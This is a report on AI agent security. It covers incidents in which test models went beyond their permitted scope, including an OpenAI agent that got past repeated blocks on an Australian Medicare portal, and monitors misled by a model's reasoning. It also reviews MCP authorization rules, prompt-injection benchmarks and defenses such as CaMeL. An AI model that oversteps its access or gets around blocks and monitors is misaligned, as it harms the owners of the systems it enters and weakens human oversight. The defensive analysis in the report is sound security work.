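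Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly on 4 August. Meta confirmed its own case the next day and, Fortune (2026) reports, promised a full retrospective after its investigation. Google learned in late July what Gemini had done in May. It informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Google said that public disclosure was unnecessary because the model had caused no harm.

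Outsiders therefore depended on the testers' own records. Those records are hard to search, and Anthropic's first review missed the January case involving Opus 4.6 because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious.

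The UK AI Security Institute noticed its own incident much sooner. It had given models internet access for a hacking exercise that began on 25 July, so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. The instructions listed the networks the models could attack and some they could not, but did not cover how they could use the rest of the internet. Models from two companies exceeded the intended scope of the exercise in 19 instances. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public view. On 28 July, security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August.

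### The Medicare statistics portal

Some models attacked the wrong target during hacking exercises, which is perhaps unsurprising because those exercises ask a model to attack something. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public data during a much more ordinary task, an internal test in which OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines. The task involved web access.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government documents. The agent, which ran without the usual safeguards of a public model, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website that produces statistical reports on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It obtained public and non-public data there. The non-public data included aggregate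 statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The website holds no records of individual patients.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in September and said the agent had bypassed repeated blocks on its requests and gained unauthorized access. The government said the agent had also written files to an internal server. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent had "scaled the fence", as TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* reports. OpenAI acknowledged that its models "took actions we did not intend" while looking up answers. The company's review found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

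Two days after the announcement, the news site The Record questioned whether the portal had restricted access at all. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the website. The portal had worked without a login for more than ten years. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page, but the site's own code still sent anyone who wanted Medicare statistics to a guest endpoint, an address that accepts requests without authentication. The same code may have published the internal file names, and the files written to the server may have been the temporary chart images that the portal had long created for visitors. On this reading, the agent may only have followed the steps set out in the website's code.

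OpenAI's email notifying the government makes that less likely. In the email, which ABC News later obtained, OpenAI's security team wrote that the model had found a way to make the server "carry out instructions" sent through the public interface. The model had read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed on 15 September that there was a vulnerability.

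The two findings are compatible. The guest endpoint explains why the agent needed no password, and according to the email, the agent then got more from the server than an ordinary visitor would. This is consistent with research by the nonprofit lab Transluce, which found that agents it linked to OpenAI had tried known attack techniques on other public data sites in May and June, also while looking for ordinary statistics. But neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote, and without them it is hard to say exactly where normal use ended.

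None of this required text from an attacker or a stolen credential. The agent needed only published figures for its task, but it could get anything that the public server could be made to release.

OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". It sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency dealt with it. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. A phone call was justified because OpenAI's own agent had used the website flaw it was reporting, though a public tip address is a normal place to report a flaw that the sender has not used.

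### Changes to test design

Blocking network access by default is the most effective change. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets rules for every organization that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. The test environment should have no internet access and should connect only to the model. Testers should verify this before each evaluation and have the model look for ways out under close human supervision. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester have to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope.

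According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It runs them in restricted environments on virtual machines, inside a network that is itself cut off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to get out. OpenAI also uses monitoring, since it no longer relies on isolation alone.

OpenAI built an "offline world" of stored web pages so that agents could still learn to use the web, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. An agent researching medicine spending in such an environment could not have reached the Australian server, but it might also have failed to find the answer, because the Medicare portal generates its reports on request.

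If a test needs a live connection, testers can list the permitted targets. Anthropic recommends putting the list in the instructions and wording boundaries as commands ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of Anthropic's replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A firewall that enforces the same list does not become less effective over later turns. But a list for the medicine-spending task would probably have included the Medicare portal, so testers also have to limit what the agent can send to a permitted site.

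Impossible tasks add to the danger because a model that cannot reach its target starts looking elsewhere. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each exercise can be solved. Giving the model a working way to quit would also help. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its broken exercise eight times, but the quit command did not work. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a permitted way to quit, the model always quit within four turns of losing its target.

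Credentials and names in an exercise should be useless outside it. Mythos 5 reached the real internet with credentials it found inside the exercise, so at least those credentials worked outside it. Anthropic's rules require the model's API key to be kept outside the test environment, where the agent can't read it. Because somebody may register a matching domain after the first check, Irregular plans to recheck fictional names before each run. Testers could also use web addresses ending in ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet, although a model may then guess that the company is fictional.

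Reviewing logs is harder for hacking exercises than for most tests. Irregular points out that ordinary security monitors flag nearly everything the model does, because it is supposed to attack. A connection to a public address is a much clearer warning if the environment should have no such connections. Monitors that read the model's reasoning can also be misled. One of Anthropic's would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's mistaken claim that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks suspicious actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

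Rules for notifying outsiders are less developed. OpenAI promised clearer procedures in August, and Irregular wants an agreed way to share evidence such as transcripts. Anthropic's rules for testers set no deadline for telling an affected organization. Anthropic took three days to notify organizations after identifying its first cases, while OpenAI took about a month in the Medicare case. A short warning could come before the full investigation, because an organization can't replace a stolen password or fix a security flaw in its website until it knows about the problem.

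## Permission rules in the Model Context Protocol

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) write rules for thousands of developers they did not choose, and nobody checks most of what those developers build. How well the protocol protects data therefore depends on what its specification requires, what it only recommends, and how many developers comply. The specification uses MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason, and MAY for an option.

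### Five versions in twenty months

MCP launched in November 2024 without authorization rules. *The New MCP Specification* (Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri) describes early MCP as a local tool for a single user. The operating system limits which files a server can open on a single machine, but developers who offered a server over the internet had to design their own login.

The March 2025 version added optional OAuth for remote servers. OAuth normally separates the authorization server, which logs the user in and issues tokens, from the resource server, which holds the data and accepts those tokens. The March rules made the MCP server act as both, so a developer who only wanted to share a calendar was also responsible for a login system. Descope (2025), which sells login software, wrote about a replacement as early as 11 April. In June, Model Context Protocol (2025) reclassified MCP servers as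 resource servers so that a company could use its existing login system.

| Version | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules |
| March 2025 | Optional OAuth, with the MCP server responsible for issuing tokens |
| June 2025 | Separate authorization servers, and tokens tied to one MCP server |
| November 2025 | Requests for wider scope midway through a task |
| July 2026 | Checks on who issued an authorization response, and no more sessions |

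Authorization has remained optional in every version of the specification, and the OAuth rules cover only servers that a client contacts over HTTP. Under the specification, local servers should take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. These credentials are often the static keys that Skverer found on about half of the servers surveyed, and no version limits what such a key can access.

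### Why a token should work at only one server

Access tokens in the Model Context Protocol are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Suppose a company's login system issues tokens for its own personnel server and for a translation server run by an outside firm. If the assistant sends the translation server a token that the personnel server also accepts, the outside firm can copy the token and use it to read the user's personnel file.

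To prevent this, MCP requires the client to name the intended server whenever it requests a token, so that the authorization server can write that name into the token as its audience. Each MCP server must reject tokens meant for another server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that this binding works only if the authorization server supports it. If a company's older login system ignores the name, the MCP server has to verify in some other way that the token is meant for it.

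A server also must not pass a client's token on to another service. If the personnel server needs figures from a payroll service, it must obtain a separate token from the payroll service's authorization server. A draft of the rules, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, explains that the payroll service might otherwise treat a forwarded token as the personnel server's own, or as already checked. A payroll service that accepted forwarded tokens would also accept tokens stolen from the personnel server.

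The audience check was already mandatory in November 2025, but one of the TypeScript kit's October 2026 security notices concerned servers that did not perform it.

### One authorization flow, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a project plan on the company's file server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the following exchange:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The file server refuses it with error 401, names the scope it needs (files:read), and gives the address of a document about its authorization.
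2. The client reads the document to find the right authorization server and records that server's official name, called the issuer.
3. The client identifies itself to the authorization server, for example by pointing to a public web page that describes the application.
4. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server. Its request contains the scope, the file server's address and a hash of a secret that the client has just generated.
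5. The user logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back with a one-time code and, ideally, its issuer name.
6. The client compares this name with the one it recorded. If they match, it exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. Someone who intercepted only the code could not do this.
7. The client attaches the token to every request, and the file server checks each time that the token is valid and meant for it.

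The user then asks the assistant to correct a date in the plan. The file server refuses with error 403 and names the missing scope, files:write. The client adds this scope to the one it already had, sends the user back to the browser to approve both, and repeats the request with a new token. The November version, Model Context Protocol (2025), encouraged servers to list the old scopes along with the new one. The July version makes the client responsible for combining them, so that approving one permission does not remove another.

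The agent therefore starts with narrow access, but nothing in the flow reduces that access after it expands. Once the agent has corrected one date, the client still holds a token that can change files, and later approvals can only add permissions. The initial access also depends on the server. If the file server names no scope in step 1, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to be minimal, but a careless developer may include every scope the server supports.

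The consent screen also does not show why the agent is requesting more access. If a prompt injection in the plan had caused the attempt to write, the user would see the same genuine page from the company's login system.

Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) describes two further limits. Scopes are too coarse to express a rule such as "this agent may read the ledger but never transfer more than a certain amount". The token identifies only the host application, so the server cannot distinguish between 200 agents running behind one host. Tigera sells software that fills these gaps, but it thinks a protocol should leave them open.

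### Why the July 2026 version removed sessions

Before July 2026, a remote server could give each client a session ID, which the client returned in a header with every request. The server could use this ID to keep track of a shopping cart or an open browser between calls. In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, Alexander (2026) argued for abolishing sessions because applications defined them differently. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one from launch until the user closed them. A server that stored data by session could therefore lose it between two calls in one application and share it across all of a user's conversations in another.

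The official Python SDK also looked up sessions by ID alone, without checking that the request came from the user who had started the session. Anyone with a valid login who obtained another user's session ID could take over that session. HashiCorp's Terraform server had a similar flaw.

The July version has no sessions, and a protected server has to check the token on each request. Few developers will likely have to redesign their servers because of this change. In Alexander's automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers, 90% never mentioned session IDs and only 2.5% stored application data under them.

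### Server questions and shared results

A server sometimes needs an answer from the user during a call, such as confirmation before it deletes three files. Earlier versions of the protocol let the server send such a question over an open connection, and recommended but did not require that it wait for a related request. The server can now send a question only in reply to a client's request, and the client then repeats the request with the answer attached. A compromised server can no longer send the user questions when no request is pending, but it can still send a misleading one whenever the agent calls one of its tools.

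Another change concerns caches, which store results so that a client does not have to fetch them again. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), the server labels each cacheable result "public" or "private". A gateway that handles traffic for a whole company may serve a public result to any user, but it may reuse a private one only for requests with the same authorization. The labels apply to lists, such as the list of tools, and to documents a client reads from the server as resources. *Caching* does not list ordinary tool results, such as the hits from a mailbox search, as cacheable.

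If a developer wrongly labels an employee's document as public, a caching gateway can serve it to a colleague. The specification tells servers not to rely on the label alone for access control, but a request that the gateway answers from its cache never reaches the server's access check. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python kit labels every result private and already out of date by default, so a developer who ignores the feature gets the safe behavior.

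### Checking who issued the response

A host connected to a dozen MCP servers may deal with nearly as many authorization servers. In a mix-up attack, someone who controls one of these authorization servers tricks the client into sending it a code issued by an honest one. The comparison in step 6 prevents this because the honest server's name in the response will not match the name of the attacker's server in the client's records. The secret from step 4 does not prevent it, because the client sends the secret to the attacker along with the code.

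This protection has a gap because authorization servers are advised (SHOULD) but not required to include their name. If the name is missing and the server has not announced that it supplies one, the client continues without the check. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later version. A related rule already ties the client's registration to one issuer, so the client may not present credentials from one authorization server to another.

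### Roots and Sampling

The July version also deprecates two features that affect data. Roots let the host tell a server which folders to work in. Sampling lets a server ask the host to run a prompt through the user's model and return the answer, so the server's developer does not need a separate account with a model provider. Both features still work, but new software should not adopt them, and the maintainers must wait at least twelve months before removing them (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

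Roots told honest servers which folders to use but did not stop any server from accessing others. The suggested replacements are to put folder names in tool arguments or in the server's configuration. Both still rely on the server's code to enforce the folder limit, and the code in Anthropic's Git server failed to do so.

Sampling posed a greater risk because it gave the server a direct way to send text to the user's model. A server could also ask the host to include context from "allServers", and unless the host declined, the model's answer might contain data from the user's other connections. The maintainers now advise server developers to call a model provider directly. This keeps a server's prompts out of the user's host, but the server's operator then decides which AI company processes the data.

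On all these points the final text follows the release candidate of 21 May, which Model Context Protocol had announced ten weeks earlier. The pre-release change list, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, required every request to carry the client application's name, but the final version only recommends this. The change removes little protection, because clients supply the name themselves and nobody verifies it.

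### How much of the NSA's criticism the revision answers

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA criticized both the specification and the software built on it. The July revision addresses some of these criticisms.

| NSA's criticism | Position after July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Authorization is optional | Unchanged |
| The protocol defines no link between a session and an identity | Largely answered where a server uses authorization, since sessions are gone and each request carries a token |
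| Clients and servers cannot exchange role permissions | Unchanged, apart from an optional extension for companies |
| The protocol requires no token lifetime or rotation | Lifetimes are still only a recommendation, and one kind of rotation was already mandatory |
| Logging rules are thin | Still no duty to keep an audit log |

The NSA also objected that MCP lets servers make requests of clients, which reverses the usual arrangement. The revision addresses this well, because a server can now only reply.

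The NSA's account of rotation is incomplete. Many authorization servers issue a refresh token, which the client uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Rotation replaces the refresh token at each use, so that a stolen copy soon stops working or its use reveals the theft. The November 2025 version already required this for public clients, which are applications such as desktop programs that cannot keep their own password secret. But the NSA is right that no version sets a maximum token lifetime, so an access token that lasts a year complies with the specification.

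The extension for companies lets an administrator approve a connector once for the whole organization. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), employees receive it through their existing groups in the company's login system. The extension controls who can use a server, which is part of what the NSA wanted, but the server still has to limit which tools and records each role can use. The extension also removes the consent screen, where an employee might have noticed that a connector's permissions were too broad.

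The revision also deprecates the Logging feature, which lets servers send log messages to clients, but it standardizes the labels that let a company follow one tool call from the host through the server to the services behind it. These labels would make a leak much easier to reconstruct, but only for organizations that choose to record them.

### An attempt to measure the protocol's effect

The NSA gave no measurements. In *Breaking the Protocol* (January 2026), Maloyan and Namiot tried to measure how much MCP itself helps attackers. They connected the same tools to models through MCP servers and through direct function calls, then ran the same attacks on both setups. Of the 847 scenarios, 398 were adapted from AgentDojo, 312 were adapted from a similar benchmark called InjecAgent, and 137 were new. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

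| Attack | Success with direct calls | Success with MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in a document that a server supplies | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool result | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| One server misusing another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Hostile prompt through Sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% |
| All attacks | 26.4% | 52.8% |

According to the abstract, MCP raises attack success by 23–41%. These figures are percentage points, and the range excludes the attack through documents, whose success rate rose by 16.6 points.

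It is also unclear why the protocol would make such a difference. A model receives only the text that the host puts in its context, and the researchers say they kept the tools, hostile text and prompting the same. They attribute the largest gap to the lack of isolation between servers, but direct function calls also put every tool's results in one context. Some other difference between the two setups may have contributed. The results are stronger evidence that these attacks worked on 2024 models than that MCP doubled their success.

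The Sampling result does not have this problem, because direct calls have no equivalent feature. The hosts Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue all displayed a server's prompt without distinguishing it from the user's own. Deprecating Sampling will eventually close this attack route. The paper's other two criticisms still apply, since servers declare their own capabilities without proof and the protocol does not isolate one server's results from another's.

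Maloyan and Namiot also measured what isolation would cost.

| Data passing between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed freely | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Blocked | 8.7% | 61.8% |

A prompt instruction never to pass data between servers without the user's consent lowered the attack success rate only to 47.2%. The researchers propose an extension called AttestMCP, in which servers prove their capabilities with signed certificates, every message is signed, and the user approves transfers between servers. They report that it cut the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message.

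That result is probably too favorable. AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user about transfers. In the isolation test, asking the user left 31.7% of attacks successful, while blocking transfers completely left 8.7% successful but caused more than a third of tasks to fail. Yet the paper reports that 8.7% of attacks between servers succeed under AttestMCP, the same rate as for a complete block. The researchers also assumed that users read each prompt carefully, and acknowledge that approval fatigue would weaken the protection.

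### Identifiers that pass through the model

Without sessions, a server that needs to remember a shopping cart returns an identifier, called a handle, as a tool result, and the model includes it in later calls. Handles are therefore part of the conversation, whereas session IDs traveled in headers that the model never saw. Kale (2026) objects in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that an attacker can use a prompt injection to read or plant a handle, which then works as a valid credential.

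Alexander had anticipated this in March. Handles will end up in chat logs and in the prompts of other agents, but on a server with logins a handle should only name an object, as the address of a Google document does. The server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use it. A server without logins can check only that the caller has the handle, so Alexander recommends handles with at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime.

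The title of Kale's article is therefore too sweeping, because a stolen handle is useless at a server that checks identity. But Alexander's advice is not a requirement, and the servers most likely not to follow it are those that did not check session IDs either. The identity check also cannot stop an attack in which hostile text causes the user's own agent to open the user's cart, because both the handle and the token are valid. This is another case of the confused deputy problem.

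Zavodchik and colleagues at Akamai list other tasks that the revision leaves to developers. A server may give the client a record of an unfinished task and receive it back later, so it has to verify that nobody has altered it. Clients can attach unsigned metadata to their requests, and a server without proper checks might accept a field that claims administrator rights. Developers can also have tool arguments copied into HTTP headers, which helps network equipment route requests. If an argument contains a password or a patient's name, every proxy and log along the way may receive it.

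### What a protocol can enforce

The NSA quotes the maintainers' statement in the documentation that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." This is true of several important rules. A server cannot tell whether the host showed the user a prompt before sending a call. No message shows whether the host put private mail and a stranger's text in the same context. A malicious server will ignore any rule that only the server can check.

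But other rules concern things that one side can check about the other, and the protocol already requires some of those checks. A client must stop if the authorization server does not support the secret used in step 4, and a server must reject a token meant for another server. The maintainers could require more such checks, for example by making clients reject every authorization response without an issuer name. Maloyan and Namiot make a similar argument about Sampling. A host could have marked which prompts came from a server, but the specification did not require it, and none of the three hosts they examined did.

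Defaults in the official kits can help where the specification has to stay flexible. The specification should not require authorization for every server, since a local server usually has one user and a public weather service has nothing to protect. But a kit could block a server from starting on a public network without authorization unless the developer sets an option to allow it, much as OX Security proposed for launching local programs. This would catch some of the servers that are open by mistake. Kale cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April 2026, a count that includes servers with a login and servers that are open on purpose.

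## CaMeL and other designs that restrict data flow

An ordinary MCP host puts everything in one context and relies on the model to ignore hostile instructions. Some researchers instead assume that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model, and design the host so that a deceived model can do little harm.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is the best known of these designs. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2025, building on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads emails, files or web pages. A quarantined model reads them but cannot call tools, so hostile text in them cannot make it send an email.

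In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in his proposal. The quarantined model often has to supply a value for a tool, such as a recipient's address. Hostile text can make it return the attacker's address, and the planning model then passes that address to the tool without seeing it.

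In CaMeL, the planning model uses only the user's request to write a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its label. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

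The program comes from the user's request, so hostile text cannot add a step to it. The labels and policies limit which data the planned steps can use.

### Sending a report to the address in Bob's notes

Suppose a user asks an assistant to "send the report to the address in Bob's notes". The planning model could write this program:

```python
notes = read_file("Bob's notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
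report = read_file("Report")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

The interpreter might attach these labels:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | Bob's notes | The user and Bob |
| address | Bob's notes, through the quarantined model | The user and Bob |
| report | The report file | The user, Bob and Carol |

Suppose the policy allows an email only if the recipient may read everything in it. The interpreter checks the report's list of permitted readers, finds Bob's address and sends the email. The list comes from the report's sharing settings, so nobody can change it by writing in the notes.

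Suppose an attacker adds an instruction to the notes to forward the user's password-reset emails. The instruction has no effect, because the planning model never reads the notes and the program has no such step. A more effective attack is to replace Bob's address in the notes, or to plant text that makes the quarantined model return a different one. The program then runs normally until the last line, where the interpreter finds that the recipient is not allowed to read the report. It blocks the email or asks the user to approve it. A user who expects Bob to have a new address might still approve it.

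The policy can also let a misdirected email through or block a legitimate one. If the attacker puts Carol's address in the notes, the report goes to the wrong colleague, because Carol is allowed to read it. If Bob has written down a new private address, the interpreter blocks the email just as it would block one to the attacker's address.

Willison also points out a privacy benefit. The company that runs the planning model sees only the user's request. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own device could do it.

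### Tasks completed with and without CaMeL

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark in its original evaluation and kept task performance comparable. Later tests showed larger drops in task performance with most models.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialized agents and gave each agent its own CaMeL interpreter. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) and *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) ran CaMeL as a single agent and compared it with their own designs.

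| Test | Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Claude Fable 5, refused tasks left out | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
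| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Average of 15 open-weight models, mostly small | 59.4% | 24.9% | 16.7% | 0.1% |

(The completion rates are for tasks without an attack.)

The two newest models lost the least, probably because they are better at writing a complete program in advance. But Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, possibly because it recognized a security benchmark. The remaining 45 tasks are too few to measure a seven-point loss precisely. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Claude Fable 5's completion rate fell from 88.4% to 67.0%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 87.5% to 82.1%.

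GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so in this test CaMeL added no measurable protection and lowered the model's score by 13 points. CaMeL could still be useful, because the benchmark's attacks are old and nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt succeeded against every leading model tested.

They also ran CaMeL without data policies, so their losses come only from planning in advance. Policies can add to the loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching on the policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completed. An adapted version of CaMeL in *SecureClaw* (2026) stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw's own design.

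CaMeL also uses more computing than an unprotected agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues found a similar ratio with their smaller models, with CaMeL using 93,700 tokens per run and the unprotected agent using 28,000. Those models often wrote programs that would not run, and each of up to ten repair attempts required another call. With one model, 68% of runs never produced a working program. In a subset of runs that Li and colleagues timed, CaMeL took about 13 times as long as an unprotected agent.

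### What CaMeL's guarantee leaves out

CaMeL cannot detect whether a document is true. If a user asks for a summary of supplier reviews and an attacker has written half of them, the summary will be misleading even though every step follows the program. False data can also affect which planned steps run. If the program pays an invoice when the delivery note lists the goods as delivered, someone who can edit the note can trigger the payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) warns that an attacker can do damage in this way without departing from the plan. A policy might limit the payment's amount or recipient, but it cannot check whether the goods arrived.

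The protection against data theft depends on how good the policies are. If an administrator lets the assistant email anyone in the company, an attacker can change the recipient to another company address and the email will still pass the check. Someone also has to update the policies as employees and tools change. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he finds such policies hard to think through. Policies that are too strict also lead to approval fatigue.

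Some tasks cannot be planned in advance. If the user says "do what Anna asks in her email", the planning model cannot choose the tools without reading the email, and letting it do so would remove the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most failed tasks to committing to a plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a search returns something unexpected, while CaMeL can follow only the branches in its program. In some of their runs, an agent that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for similar ones, and the program continued with the wrong data.

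The planning model must also know the format of each tool's output, because it writes the code that processes the output before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add this format to every tool description. They consider this a modest, one-time job, though it would be bigger for a company with hundreds of tools from different suppliers.

The interpreter's tracking has gaps too. In a simplified version of an example from Garby and colleagues, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret. The program can then send an email that depends on the variable, which reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues also found a leak in the loop that restarts a failed program. Whether a policy blocked an attempt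 can reveal one bit of secret data, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

An outsider would probably find these gaps hard to exploit, because the program comes from the user's request. But they show that careful engineering does not prove a system secure. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents in which the interpreter labels every value, and they verified its protection with the proof checker Lean. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) likewise recommends replacing Python with a language designed for security, because features such as error handling make Python programs hard to control.

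### When one agent instructs another

A company may use several agents, each with its own tools, and a coordinating agent that instructs them. Protecting each agent with CaMeL does not fully protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked such a group to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

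The database agent and the coordinating agent handled the hidden text as data, as CaMeL's design requires. But the coordinating agent's program then inserted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as a trusted request from its user, so its planning model read the hidden text and added a step that emailed the data to an outside address.

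The proposed repair resembles the fix for SQL injection. Each message between agents has separate fields for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction field. None of the 949 attempted attacks on each of five models succeeded against this version, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%.

### Why detecting suspicious text is not enough

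Filters that look for hostile text are much easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL. Li and colleagues tested three such filters with Qwen3-max on AgentDojo and on AgentLAB, a benchmark of longer attacks. In AgentLAB, the attacker spreads hostile text over several records, and the harmful step becomes possible only after a series of legitimate steps.

| Protection | Successful attacks on AgentDojo | On AgentLAB |
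|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 76.3% |
| DataSentinel (filter) | 9.2% | 65.1% |
| MELON (filter) | 8.3% | 63.4% |
| PromptArmor (filter) | 0.8% | 60.3% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 0% | 29.4% |

PromptArmor looks almost perfect on AgentDojo and reduces completed tasks by only three points, but it stopped few of the longer attacks, even though they were not adapted to the filter. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows which defense is in use and rewrites the text until it gets through. Attackers in such tests have repeatedly broken defenses that depend on a model recognizing an attack. Garby and colleagues describe the result as an arms race in which attackers look for a way around each new detector. Anthropic's coding test also shows how misleading a fixed set of attacks can be, since a better-trained attack program succeeded far more often.

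A filter is still somewhat useful because it stops careless attacks with little effort and can alert an administrator. But a company should not give an agent access to private data on the assumption that the filter will work.

CaMeL's 35.2% attack success rate on AgentLAB is also a reason for caution about its guarantee, which covers only added steps and forbidden data flows. An attacker may still reach the goal through false data or a gap in the policies. CaMeL also let through 12.3% of the tool-poisoning attacks from MCPTox, which is less surprising because the planning model reads and trusts tool descriptions. A host using CaMeL therefore still needs to pin or review its tool descriptions.

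### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can apply a much simpler rule without building an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it processes untrusted input
- it can access private data or sensitive systems
- it can change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. The rule adapts Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers harmful changes.

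Meta applies its Agents Rule of Two to an assistant that reads and answers email. The developer could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, deny it access to real private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. For most users, only the restriction on sending leaves the assistant useful. The restrictions can also change during a session. For example, an agent might search the web, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens company files.

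Meta's article gives examples but no test results, so it doesn't show how many attacks the rule stops or how many tasks it prevents. Developers can easily see in advance what an agent will lose, because they choose which ability to remove, but it is hard to recognize every ability the agent has. For example, the image route that EchoLeak used did not appear in Copilot's list of tools. To address this risk, Meta's travel assistant does not visit URLs that the agent has written itself.

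Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent agent mistakes or excessive permissions, and that it fits poorly with agents that work in the background.

### Permissions that expire with the subtask

An agent may need a file for only a few minutes but keep access to it for hours. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a program that withdraws such access when the subtask ends. A contract written before the task begins lists the files and tools available at the start, the extra permissions the agent may request, the events that end those permissions, and anything the agent may never use.

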